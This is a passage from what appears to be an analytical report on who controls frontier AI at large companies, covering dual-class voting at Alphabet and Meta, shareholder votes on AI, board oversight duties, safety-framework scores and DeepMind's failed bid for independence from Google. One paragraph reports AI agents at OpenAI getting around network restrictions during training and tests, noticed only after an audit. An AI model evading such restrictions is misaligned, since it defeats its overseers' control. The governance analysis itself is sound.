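Studies of how companies organise research bear more directly on the research leader's position. Argyres and Silverman (2004), in *R&D, Organization Structure, and the Development of Corporate Technological Knowledge*, compared large US companies that ran research centrally with companies that left it to their divisions. Companies with centralised research produced patents with a larger and broader influence on later technology. This gives some support to having a single frontier AI unit rather than separate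 teams in each product group, at least for general-purpose models. But companies with ambitious research plans may be more likely to build central laboratories, so centralisation itself may not explain the difference.

*Innovation and Incentives* (Lerner and Wulf, 2007) examined the pay of corporate research heads. At companies with centralised research, heads with more long-term pay, such as stock options, oversaw more heavily cited patents. This suggests that these heads had real authority, since their incentives would hardly affect the patents if someone else made the decisions. However, Lerner and Wulf could not fully rule out the possibility that such pay attracts better research heads. Their data come from the 1980s and 1990s, when research heads did not need to request billions of dollars for chips to run a laboratory.

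Companies can also lose interest in science while still wanting its products. *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) found that company scientists across a range of industries published less between 1980 and 2006. The stock market value attributable to scientific research also fell, while the value of patents held steady. Google and Meta bucked this trend by publishing a great deal of AI research in the 2010s, but the earlier decline suggests that this openness may not last.

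### What happens to researchers after an acquisition

Several corporate AI units began as acquisitions or grew through them. In *Firm Boundaries Matter*, Seru (2014) measured how a change of owner affects research by comparing companies that merged into conglomerates with companies whose planned mergers fell through. If those mergers failed for reasons unrelated to research, the second group shows roughly what would have happened without a merger. The acquired companies went on to produce fewer and less novel patents.

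Most of the decline came from inventors who stayed but became less productive, rather than from departures. The decline was larger when the new parent moved money more actively between its divisions, which fits the prediction that researchers search less when head office is likely to intervene. Seru also found that conglomerates with more novel research tended to leave research budgets to their divisions. This need not conflict with the case for central laboratories, because where a laboratory sits is a separate question from who controls its budget. A central laboratory with its own secure budget would be consistent with both studies.

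The effect Seru found probably has the same direction in AI laboratories, but a different size. A conglomerate's new division might have little use for its parent's other assets, while an AI laboratory gains chips, data and access to users. Those gains could outweigh the loss of motivation, particularly for a laboratory that could not otherwise afford to train a large model.

Departures can still hurt the buyer. J. Daniel Kim (2018), in *Predictable Exodus*, used US Census records to follow employees of high-technology start-ups after an acquisition. About 33% left within a year, compared with 12% of regular hires at the same kinds of buyer. Employees of an acquired start-up usually have no say in the sale, and those who seemed to prefer working at start-ups were the most likely to leave. People who left were also more likely to found companies, some of which competed with the buyer. The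 figures cover all staff, so they may not describe senior researchers, whose pay often depends on staying.

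## Share classes and shareholder votes at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple

Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders combined. Larry Page and Sergey Brin can do the same at Alphabet, but only if they vote together. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple have one vote per share, and nobody at any of them has close to a majority. None of the five companies' research leaders sits on the board or holds enough shares to affect a vote.

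The exact figures for Alphabet and Meta come from their proxy statements, the documents US-listed companies send shareholders before an annual meeting. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists holdings as of 6 April 2026, and Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists them as of 1 April.

| Company | Votes per share | Largest holders | Voting power | Economic stake | Research leader on the board |
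|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Class A: 1; Class B: 10; Class C: 0 | Larry Page | 27.4% | At least 3.2% | No |
| | | Sergey Brin | 25.3% | At least 3.0% | |
| Meta | Class A: 1; Class B: 10 | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | 13.5% | No |
| Microsoft | 1 | Fund managers | Under 10% each | Same as votes | No |
| Amazon | 1 | Jeff Bezos | Under 10% | Same as votes | No |
| Apple | 1 | Fund managers | Under 10% each | Same as votes | No |

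The stakes for Page and Brin include only their Class A and B shares, not any Class C shares they own.

Alphabet's ownership table lists all 14 of its directors and executive officers. Demis Hassabis, who was still running DeepMind in April, isn't on it, so Alphabet didn't class the head of its main AI laboratory as an executive officer. At Meta, the directors and executive officers other than Zuckerberg together hold fewer than a million of the 5.6 billion votes.

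Large outside investors have little voting power at Alphabet or Meta. BlackRock, a fund manager, holds 6.2% of Meta's shares but only 2.8% of the votes. Zuckerberg owns about twice as many shares as BlackRock but has almost 22 times as many votes.

### How few shares control takes

The 9.1% threshold for a founder with ten-vote shares falls when some of the other shares carry no votes. If a fraction *v* of all shares carry votes, and one holder owns all the shares with *k* votes each, half the votes takes

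*v* / (*k* + 1)

of the company. Class C makes up 45% of Alphabet's shares, so *v* is 0.55 and the threshold is 5.0%. Class B is above that threshold, at 6.9% of all shares and 58.9% of the votes.

Page and Brin own about nine tenths of Alphabet's Class B shares and together have 52.7% of the votes, so their control of the company depends on their agreeing, whereas Zuckerberg can control Meta's shareholder votes alone. If Page and Brin disagreed and every share were voted, outside shareholders would decide the result, with Page needing about 48% of their votes to win and Brin about 52%.

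Page and Brin hold only a thin majority of the votes at Alphabet. Holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can convert them at any time into Class A shares, which carry one. If Page and Brin converted and sold about 71 million Class B shares, less than a tenth of what they hold, they would fall below half of the votes. At Meta, Zuckerberg could sell about 111 million, or a third of his, before losing his majority. All three could sell a little more and still cast most of the votes counted, because some outside shareholders never vote. If Page and Brin voted all their Alphabet shares in June 2026, they cast about 60% of the votes counted on most items.

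Class C shares protect this margin. The founders can sell any they own without giving up a vote, and Alphabet uses them for stock-based pay. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data from filings, put the cost of that pay at $24.95 billion for 2025. After an increase that shareholders approved in June, the stock plan covers about 1.02 billion shares, counting awards already made and those still available. All are Class C, so issuing them reduces existing shareholders' economic stakes without changing their voting power.

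If the same 1.02 billion shares had been Class A, they would have added 1.02 billion votes to the existing 14.18 billion and reduced the founders' share of the vote from 52.7% to 49.2%. Page and Brin would probably still win most shareholder votes, but they could no longer be certain of it. Meta gives its executives and directors Class A shares, which slightly dilute Zuckerberg's votes, but this matters much less because his majority is larger.

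Because Class C shares carry no votes, a researcher at Google DeepMind can build up a large holding of Alphabet stock without gaining a say in shareholder decisions. A Microsoft researcher's shares do carry votes, but far too few to affect the outcome.

### The argument over one vote per share

In 2026, NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan asked Alphabet and Meta to move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years. Mercy Investment Services joined the request at Alphabet, where the two argue that the company takes the public's money but denies the public an equal say, even though Page and Brin no longer run it. They add that insiders' ten-vote shares were the main reason Alphabet could create nonvoting Class C shares over other shareholders' opposition, and that employees paid in Class C shares can't hold executives to account.

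At Meta, NorthStar cited privacy fines, a $190 million settlement of a shareholder lawsuit, and a $214 billion drop in the company's market value in October 2025, after its AI spending alarmed investors. The drop is the example most closely related to frontier AI strategy. Investors who disliked the spending could sell their shares but could not threaten to replace the person who had ordered it.

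Alphabet's board replied that the share structure protects the company from short-term pressure and lets it take large risks, and gave AI as an example. It quoted the founders' 2004 promise of a structure "designed for stability over long time horizons" and pointed to its independent chair and annual elections as checks on management. Meta's board argued that its structure lets it focus on the long term, and added that "various studies" show such structures don't hinder performance.

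That last claim is selective, because Cremers and colleagues found a discount at older dual-class companies. Alphabet's claim about AI has more support, since Lel and colleagues found that research output fell after bans on dual-class shares. But Microsoft and Amazon have also spent enormous sums on AI without a founder's votes to protect them, so supervoting shares don't seem necessary for such spending while investors support it. They would matter more if investors turned against it, as some did at Meta.

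### What outside shareholders wanted

Alphabet's equal-voting proposal got 31.1% of the vote in June 2026, up from 30.6% the year before. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimated that it would have got 95.9% excluding Class B shares. Meta's equal-voting proposal got 26.4% in May, or about 85% excluding Class B shares, based on the vote counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

Class B shareholders cast so many votes that a proposal supported by every Class A voter but no Class B voter would have received only about 32% at Alphabet and 31% at Meta. The official results were close to those limits.

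Neither company publishes results by class, so the estimates rest on an assumption. The method takes every Class B share to have voted, and to have voted as the board recommended. It subtracts those votes from the side the board favoured and from the total, and treats the remainder as the outside vote. For Alphabet's proposal, the calculation in millions of votes is

3,847 / (12,370 − 8,358) = 95.9%.

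*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* calls the assumption conservative, but for shareholder proposals the assumption gives the highest possible estimate of outside support. Actual outside support would be lower if some Class B holders did not vote, because more of the votes against would then have come from Class A. It would also be lower if some Class B holders voted for the proposal, because fewer of the votes in favour would then have come from Class A.

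Directors and executive officers own 92.2% of Class B shares and presumably voted with the board. Even if every other Class B holder voted for equal voting, support among Class A voters would have been about 80%. Many Class A shares weren't voted, however, so 95.9% of those voted corresponds to about 66% of all Class A shares.

Inferring how Zuckerberg voted at Meta requires far fewer assumptions. Meta's filing records almost every Class B share as present, and Zuckerberg owns 99.8% of the Class B shares. The votes against the equal-voting proposal were more than twice the total votes Class A holders cast on it, so Zuckerberg must have voted against it.

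In another proposal, the Illinois state treasurer and a Schroders fund asked Meta to publish vote results by share class, which would have made these estimates unnecessary. Meta's board replied that shareholders could already make "informed assessments" from its disclosures. The proposal got 20.1% of the vote, or an estimated 65% without Class B shares. Publishing the results would officially confirm the disagreement among shareholders, but it is hard to see how else it would harm the company.

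### Proposals about AI

Outside shareholders were far less united about AI than about voting rights. The table gives results for the proposals most directly about AI. The percentages for Alphabet and Meta include abstentions in the total and those in Microsoft (2025) do not, but the difference is small.

| Proposal | Company and meeting | Official result | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
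| Report on oversight of data used for AI | Microsoft, December 2025 | 13.4% | No Class B |
| | Alphabet, June 2026 | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| | Meta, May 2026 | 10.1% | 32.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet, June 2026 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on AI tools for oil and gas | Microsoft, December 2025 | 8.8% | No Class B |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | Meta, May 2026 | 6.6% | 21.2% |
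| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | Alphabet, June 2026 | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on censorship in generative AI | Microsoft, December 2025 | 0.7% | No Class B |

None of the AI proposals in the table would have passed under one vote per share, so founder control didn't change any of the outcomes, but it made support for several proposals look much smaller.

The audit committee proposal came closest to addressing who oversees frontier AI strategy. A Canadian shareholder association filed it for the United Church of Canada's pension plan. The filers wanted the committee to review Alphabet's AI strategies and policies and take significant matters to the full board. They objected that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties in October 2025 while increasing its spending on AI. They named Microsoft among the companies that already give a board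 committee responsibility for AI.

Alphabet's board answered that all the directors oversee AI strategy, with help from a new risk committee. Even excluding Class B shares, barely one vote in nine supported the proposal to change a committee's charter. Shareholders may have been satisfied with the board's answer, or may have thought the change would achieve little. Most of the investors who wanted more power over Alphabet didn't support this attempt to direct how its board handles AI.

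Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft faced nearly the same shareholder proposal on AI data, which allows a rough comparison. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, filed it at Alphabet and Meta, asking for a report on the risks of using outside data improperly to develop and train AI. Meta's board responded that the company already explains its practices, including its use of public Facebook and Instagram posts for training. At Microsoft, the proponent complained that the company published no measure of how well its AI data ethics efforts worked, according to PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation*, an entry in an investor network's database.

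About a third of outside votes at Alphabet and Meta supported this proposal, against 13% at Microsoft. Investors may trust Microsoft more with data. Or some investors may vote against the board at Alphabet and Meta to express general discontent, knowing that the founders' votes already decide the result. If so, the estimates without Class B overstate the support these shareholders would give if their votes could change the result.

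Microsoft's shareholders showed more interest in where the company operates and whom it serves. In December 2025, 27.5% voted for a report on data operations in places with serious human rights problems, and 26.3% voted for one on how well Microsoft checks for human rights risks. Both are large minorities for proposals the board opposed, and no founder's votes were involved.

The second proposal returns at Microsoft's annual meeting on 8 December 2026 (*Annual Meeting*, 2026). It formally requests only a report on whether customers, such as armed forces, are misusing Microsoft's AI and cloud technology. According to *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a supporting statement by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, the filers now hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, up from $80 million a year earlier. That is still a tiny fraction of the company, so the proposal depends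 on the votes of the big fund managers. The statement alleges that Microsoft did not find out that the Israeli military had stored mass surveillance data on its cloud until journalists reported it. A majority vote would still put pressure on the board over Microsoft's choice of customers, one of the main decisions in a frontier AI strategy.

### What a shareholder vote can decide

All of Alphabet's and Meta's directors stand for election every year, so Page and Brin together can fill every seat on Alphabet's board, and Zuckerberg can do the same at Meta. Elon Musk's supervoting shares give him similar power at SpaceX, which owns xAI. At Alibaba, a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate most of the board.

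Other shareholders at Alphabet and Meta can only register an objection. Meta's vote counts imply that about 56% of the votes outside Class B were withheld from John Elkann, a director who also runs the investment company Exor, but he was re-elected with 83% of the total. Alphabet's closest case was its chair, John Hennessy, who got 85.0% of the official vote and an estimated 53.8% without Class B.

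Microsoft's ordinary shareholders could replace the whole board if enough of them agreed, but they have shown no sign of wanting to. In December 2025 every director got more than 91% of the votes cast, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, got 93.5%. Holders of 85% of the 7.43 billion shares entitled to vote took part, so apathy doesn't explain the result. Nadella's authority over Microsoft's AI research depends on this support, which he could lose if the company performed badly enough for long enough. At Meta, Zuckerberg would keep his authority through the same performance for as long as he kept his voting control.

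Shareholders' right to put proposals on the ballot may soon shrink. In 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in their proxy statements. *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026) reports that Microsoft agreed to keep accepting shareholder proposals through 2027. *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026), a newsletter post, describes this as a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, which has since asked Oracle for a similar commitment. If the rule is rescinded, shareholders at other companies may depend on each company's willingness to include their proposals.

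The proposals on AI asked for reports, assessments and a change to a committee's duties, so even a successful one wouldn't have set a research direction. A board could also turn down such a request even if a majority supported it. Shareholders who wanted a different research programme would have to change the board. At Microsoft that would take a coalition of investors with billions of shares, while at Alphabet, Page and Brin could do it themselves. As directors, they can also argue for what they want at board meetings.

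## What boards of directors can decide and what they are recorded as deciding

A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, which no research leader or ordinary shareholder can do. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, the directors choose the chief executive and the board's chair. They also evaluate strategy, oversee acquisitions and major risks, and can hire their own lawyers and experts without asking management.

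Delaware law sets no amount above which spending needs a board vote. Each board decides how much to delegate, and usually keeps the power to approve the largest commitments, such as major acquisitions and data centre programmes. Courts rarely second-guess these decisions. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted properly if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the outcome. A board can therefore approve or refuse a very large AI budget with little legal risk.

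The board's power over the research leader is less direct. Alphabet's guidelines don't require a board vote on who runs DeepMind. Meta's 2026 proxy statement doesn't list the Chief AI Officer among its executive officers, and the board's compensation committee approves stock awards only for executive officers and directors. The committee has delegated all other awards to one director, the chief financial officer and the chief legal officer, each of whom can act alone. Even a very large offer to an AI researcher may therefore never reach the board.

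Boards also lack time and information. Alphabet's and Meta's each met eight times in 2025, and both rely on management's reports to learn about risks. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a board is an overloaded boss that has formal authority but is unlikely to be well informed. Alphabet's guidelines encourage management to bring other managers to board meetings, but a research leader has no right to attend. DeepMind's leaders presented to the board in 2018.

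Even people much closer to the work than directors can miss a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how AI agents at OpenAI got around network restrictions during internal training and tests. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. Directors who depended on those engineers' reports could hardly have understood it sooner.

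Zuckerberg can also replace Meta's directors, and those elected with his votes could stay on if he lost his majority. If his Class B shares ever fell below half of the votes, directors would automatically switch to staggered three-year terms, and the sitting board would assign those terms and fill any vacancies.

### The duty to oversee critical risks

Shareholders can sue directors for ignoring serious risks, though they seldom win. The leading Delaware case is *In re Caremark* (1996), which concerned a healthcare company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they make no effort to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore the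 problems it reveals, but not if they are merely careless.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened directors' duty of oversight. Three people died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, and a shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream. Alphabet and Meta sell much more than AI, but both describe it as central to their strategy, so a court might treat compliance with AI safety law as similarly critical.

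Directors' duty of oversight is mainly about making sure the company obeys the law. In 2009 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about subprime mortgages, because it saw the losses as the result of business risk. A board that approved unnecessary data centres would probably avoid liability for the same reason.

A broken safety promise could put directors at greater legal risk. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks. Breaking such a promise can break the law, which gives directors a reason to ask whether the company is keeping it. Directors can largely meet their duty by creating a committee, scheduling reports and acting on warnings of illegality. The duty doesn't require them to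 have a view on which models to train.

### Boards in the published safety frameworks

Few developers give their boards a clear role in decisions about dangerous models. Stelling and colleagues scored developers on 65 criteria from a proposed AI risk management system that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores. Scores ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, with vague wording such as "may consider" scoring lower than a firm promise.

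Two criteria concern oversight of executives: whether a board committee oversees all decisions involving risk, and whether a body outside the board provides oversight. The combined score is the average of the two.

| Developer | Board committee | Body outside the board | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 0% | 5% |
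| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stelling and colleagues count OpenAI, Naver and Anthropic as having board-level risk committee oversight, but a fairer count would include only OpenAI and Naver. Anthropic's board approved the policy and received reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, but it had no designated risk committee. Anthropic's high combined score comes from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that also received those reports. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information from executives, and the board can reverse the executives' decisions. Naver's framework leaves the final decision to the board or its risk management committee.

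A score of zero can be misleading because the scoring considered only the frameworks. Google DeepMind scored 0% for a board committee even though Alphabet created a board risk committee in October 2025. Developers gain little in the overall ranking by describing their boards better, because the board committee criterion is only 2.5% of the total weight. A perfect score would have raised Google DeepMind's overall result from 20% to about 22.5%.

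Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, so they may no longer hold after the February 2026 revision. Meta's April 2026 framework might earn some credit for mentioning the board's oversight of compliance, but it leaves launch decisions to executives, so the main finding about Meta still holds.

### Committees at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. According to Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement, the committee can investigate any matter it considers necessary, with full access to the company's records, facilities and employees. The proxy's summary of the committee's duties doesn't mention AI, and the committee met only once in 2025.

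The new committee's members are Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, who also make up the whole Audit Committee. Ferguson chairs both. The new committee therefore gives the same three directors a separate place to discuss risk. The Audit Committee met 13 times in 2025 and still oversees infrastructure risks, including capacity, so it is the committee most directly concerned with whether Alphabet has enough computing power. The full board remains responsible for strategy and product innovation.

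Alphabet also has an Executive Committee for high-level business and strategic matters. Larry Page chairs it, and Sergey Brin and Sundar Pichai are the other members. It held no meetings in 2025, but this is little evidence of how much influence the founders have, because the three can talk without calling a meeting.

Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* listed "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation" among that committee's responsibilities. The committee was one of those Meta abolished when it reorganised its board committees in June 2025. Its successor has a narrower role on paper. The *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) covers product and regulatory compliance, which Meta's proxy statement says includes generative AI.

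A separate committee at Meta reviews strategic initiatives, including those in technology and product development. *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025) never mentions AI and lets the committee review and recommend, but not veto a project. The committee met twice in 2025. Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, wrote to shareholders that the whole board had overseen the company's AI strategy, including frontier models, hiring and infrastructure. His letter doesn't identify any AI proposal that the directors changed or rejected.

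Some of Meta's directors had financial ties to its AI business. Marc Andreessen sits on the Risk & Strategy Committee, and in 2025 Meta bought WaveForms AI, in which his venture capital firm had a stake. Hock Tan runs Broadcom, a chip company that did business with Meta, and until May 2026 he served on the Audit & Privacy Committee, which reviews transactions with directors' companies. Meta's board decided that these ties did not interfere with either man's independent judgment. Directors who understand AI well are likely to have investments or business in it, so a board may have to choose between directors with that expertise and directors without financial ties to the field.

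Microsoft assigns corporate social responsibility to its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. The Canadian investors probably meant this committee when they praised Microsoft for giving a board committee responsibility for AI. Microsoft's *Board Committees* states that only independent directors serve on its committees. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft their highest score for internal audit, 50%, because its framework is subject to independent internal audit.

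Under Amazon's framework, evaluators who find that a model exceeds a critical capability threshold report it to the senior vice president whose team is developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. These executives may then tell the board, but the reporting rule quoted by Stelling and colleagues doesn't require them to.

### Applying the test from *Who Can Say No?*

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter test of whether anyone can really stop a model. A company should publish:

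- the name of the person who owns the decision;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect;
- a number that somebody else can measure;
- evidence that someone has used the power to stop, or tested it under independent observation.

A company can also meet the last requirement by admitting that it has done neither. Committees and job titles don't count as decision owners. The most informative number, in their view, is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. A high number of stops is ambiguous because it could mean careful supervision or poor work earlier.

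They cite the Swiss financial regulator as an example of why it matters whether a power is used. The regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. A board's power to dismiss a chief executive could be just as ineffective if nobody expects the directors to use it.

The table applies the test to Alphabet and Meta, using their board documents and safety frameworks.

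| Requirement | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision owner | No; the framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function" | Partly; the framework gives the job titles of two executives |
| Date | Partly; the risk committee dates from October 2025, but this isn't a date for a power to stop models | Yes; Meta announced the current framework in April 2026 |
| Number | No; the company reports committee meetings, not challenged or changed decisions | No; the same |
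| Stop used or tested | No example given | No example given |

Meta does better because outsiders can at least work out which executives decide. Neither company passes, although either could have a private procedure that the test doesn't count.

### When a board disagrees with its chief executive

OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, governed a nonprofit and had no shareholders who could replace it. At a listed company, directors could overrule the chief executive on AI without outsiders finding out. Proxy statements report how often directors met and how many meetings they attended, but not how they voted on particular projects. Alphabet also expects its directors to keep their deliberations confidential.

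Some formal decisions can't show disagreement because they have to be unanimous. Alphabet's compensation committee, for example, acted by unanimous written consent 18 times in 2025. A chief executive who expects to lose a vote may also reduce the budget or withdraw the proposal before the meeting. The lack of a recorded defeat is therefore weak evidence either that directors always agree or that they have quietly restrained anyone.

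US securities rules require a listed company to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect certain board records if they have credible grounds to suspect wrongdoing. The shareholder in the Blue Bell case used this right to obtain board minutes, which showed no regular discussion of food safety.

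## DeepMind's negotiations with Google for independence, 2014 to 2021

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. For most of the next seven years, DeepMind's leaders tried to negotiate independence from Google, an effort code-named Project Mario. The two sides signed the outline of a deal, but Google ended the talks in 2021 and kept full ownership.

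The fullest account is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, which the magazine Colossus excerpted in March 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* reports that Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, so the book is probably more reliable on what Hassabis wanted than on why Google's executives acted as they did.

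| Fact | DeepMind, 2014–2021 |
|---|---|
| Who held the votes | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had a majority at Google and then at Alphabet, which owned all of DeepMind |
| Whom Hassabis answered to | In practice Page, until Sundar Pichai succeeded him as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019 |
| Who controlled computing and money | Google and Alphabet |
| The disagreement | Whether DeepMind should become independent |
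| Who prevailed | Pichai |

### What Google promised in the sale

*Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google was paying more than $500 million for DeepMind and had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. Suleyman said in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that DeepMind had made the board a condition of the sale.

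Five years after the sale, Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, an article in The Economist's magazine 1843, described a much stronger version of the promise, a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as people, whenever DeepMind might create it. One source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind also expected to run as a separate entity while using Google's money and computing power.

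On paper, this gave the founders a share of formal authority over any AGI they built. But AGI didn't exist yet, and somebody would first have to decide that a particular model qualified. Until then, Google had the ordinary rights of an owner. Hodson's description of the contract's force also comes from one anonymous person, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it. The founders later spent years asking for secure legal control of AGI, which suggests that they didn't feel well protected by the contract.

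Accounts differ on how badly DeepMind needed a buyer. Hodson writes that the company had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. According to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Mallaby's book, DeepMind had uncomfortable funding constraints, and its early investor Peter Thiel had decided by late 2012 not to invest more. Either way, DeepMind's bargaining position was strongest in 2013. Facebook offered more money than Google, and Elon Musk tried to buy the company in early 2014.

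Hassabis rejected Facebook because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to recognize that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power. That was a sensible reason to sell, but relying on Google for computing power would also make it very hard for DeepMind to leave.

### A safety board that met once

The safety board held its only meeting in August 2015, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended. That December Musk helped found OpenAI, a rival laboratory, and Hoffman was among its first backers. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis was angry because he believed the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them against him.

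The safety board failed largely because it needed outsiders who understood the technology, and in 2015 many of those people were also interested in building it. Google had little to do with this failure, but it also had no obvious reason to appoint different members and call another meeting of a body that might one day limit its rights. DeepMind couldn't easily force Google to do so, because Google chose DeepMind's directors.

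Google announced in the same month that a new parent company, Alphabet, would own Google and several smaller businesses. Page would be Alphabet's chief executive, and Pichai would run Google. This gave DeepMind a possible way to leave Google while staying within Alphabet, but it now had to persuade Pichai as well as Page.

### Nine seats and a term sheet

DeepMind's leaders next sought a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Either side would have needed at least two of the independents to win a disputed vote. Alphabet would have given up its usual right to choose every director.

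Such a board's ability to protect DeepMind would have depended on who chose its independent members. If Alphabet could have replaced two of them by itself, it would effectively have had five votes.

By 2016 the negotiations had produced a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal's main points that precedes the full contracts. Pichai objected that AI was central to Google's products.

The objection was reasonable for someone in Pichai's job. If search, advertising and phones were all going to run on AI, a Google chief executive would not want a board outside Google's control deciding what the company's best researchers worked on. Hart and Moore's argument that assets that depend on each other should have one owner also supports Pichai's position.

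DeepMind still contributed little to Google's products. It billed other Alphabet companies £54 million in 2017, about a quarter of the £200 million it spent on staff. Its best-known product work was a cooling system for Google's data centres, which DeepMind said had cut the energy bill by 40%. Some insiders told Hodson that claims like this were exaggerated. Pichai's argument therefore depended mostly on AI's future value.

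DeepMind's research successes put Hassabis in an awkward position. They raised the company's profile and gave him more influence, but they also made DeepMind more valuable to Google, which then had more to lose by letting it go. An unsuccessful DeepMind might have found it easier to leave, but it would have struggled to find another funder.

### The plan to leave without Google's money

DeepMind's alternative was to raise $5 billion from outsiders and become a company limited by guarantee, a legal form British charities often use. Such a company has no shares, so nobody can buy a majority of its votes or collect its profits as dividends. Its members promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails, and its constitution can commit it to a public purpose.

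Hoffman, who had backed OpenAI after attending DeepMind's safety board, pledged $1 billion, a fifth of the target. His pledge showed that the plan was more than a bluff.

Even the full $5 billion might not have lasted long. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 and £477 million, or about $660 million, in 2019. At the 2019 rate, the money would have covered losses for about seven and a half years. If losses had kept growing by 30% a year, their average rate from 2017 to 2019, it would have lasted less than five years. An independent DeepMind would also have had to buy computing power, quite possibly from Google.

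The bigger obstacle was that Google owned DeepMind's contracts and intellectual property. The founders could resign, but they couldn't take the company's code, patents or agreements with them. They would have had to start a new laboratory, while Google could keep running the old one and possibly sue anyone who copied its work.

Many of the researchers were loyal to Hassabis, though, and a mass resignation would have hurt Google badly. Hodson thought their loyalty gave Hassabis considerable power over Google, DeepMind's only shareholder, because Google would rather employ the researchers than lose them to Facebook or Apple.

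Leaving Google would also have cost the founders money. Part of their payment for DeepMind depended on staying, and a source close to the company told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed back the date when they could leave with that money by two years. Hodson estimated that Hassabis's stock was worth around £100 million, but doubted that money would decide the matter for Hassabis, who seemed interested in it mainly as a way to continue his work. If continuing the work mattered most to him, he had another reason to stay, because leaving would have meant giving up the code and the chips.

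So the threat to leave was strong enough to keep Google negotiating, but not to make it agree. Hart and Moore's theory predicts roughly this when one side owns the assets and the other has skills it can take elsewhere.

### A signed deal that collapsed

In 2017 the talks turned to a plan to split the unit. A split could have met Pichai's objection by keeping the people who worked on Google's products at Google while the long-term research left, but general-purpose AI is hard to divide this way because the same methods and often the same people are useful for both. *Book review* describes significant tension between Hassabis and Pichai around this time, and says Pichai comes across in Mallaby's book as a bit short-sighted about AI's potential.

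DeepMind's leaders took their case for independence to Alphabet's board in 2018. They also got a signed term sheet for a spin-out with $15 billion of funding over ten years. That would have averaged $1.5 billion a year, more than twice DeepMind's loss in 2019, and would have paid for independence at least for a while.

Two other people support the main points of this account. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that DeepMind had tried to become a "global interest company", a company limited by guarantee with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. Its charter would have included an ethics and safety mission for developing AGI, and it could have spent much of its income on scientific and social projects.

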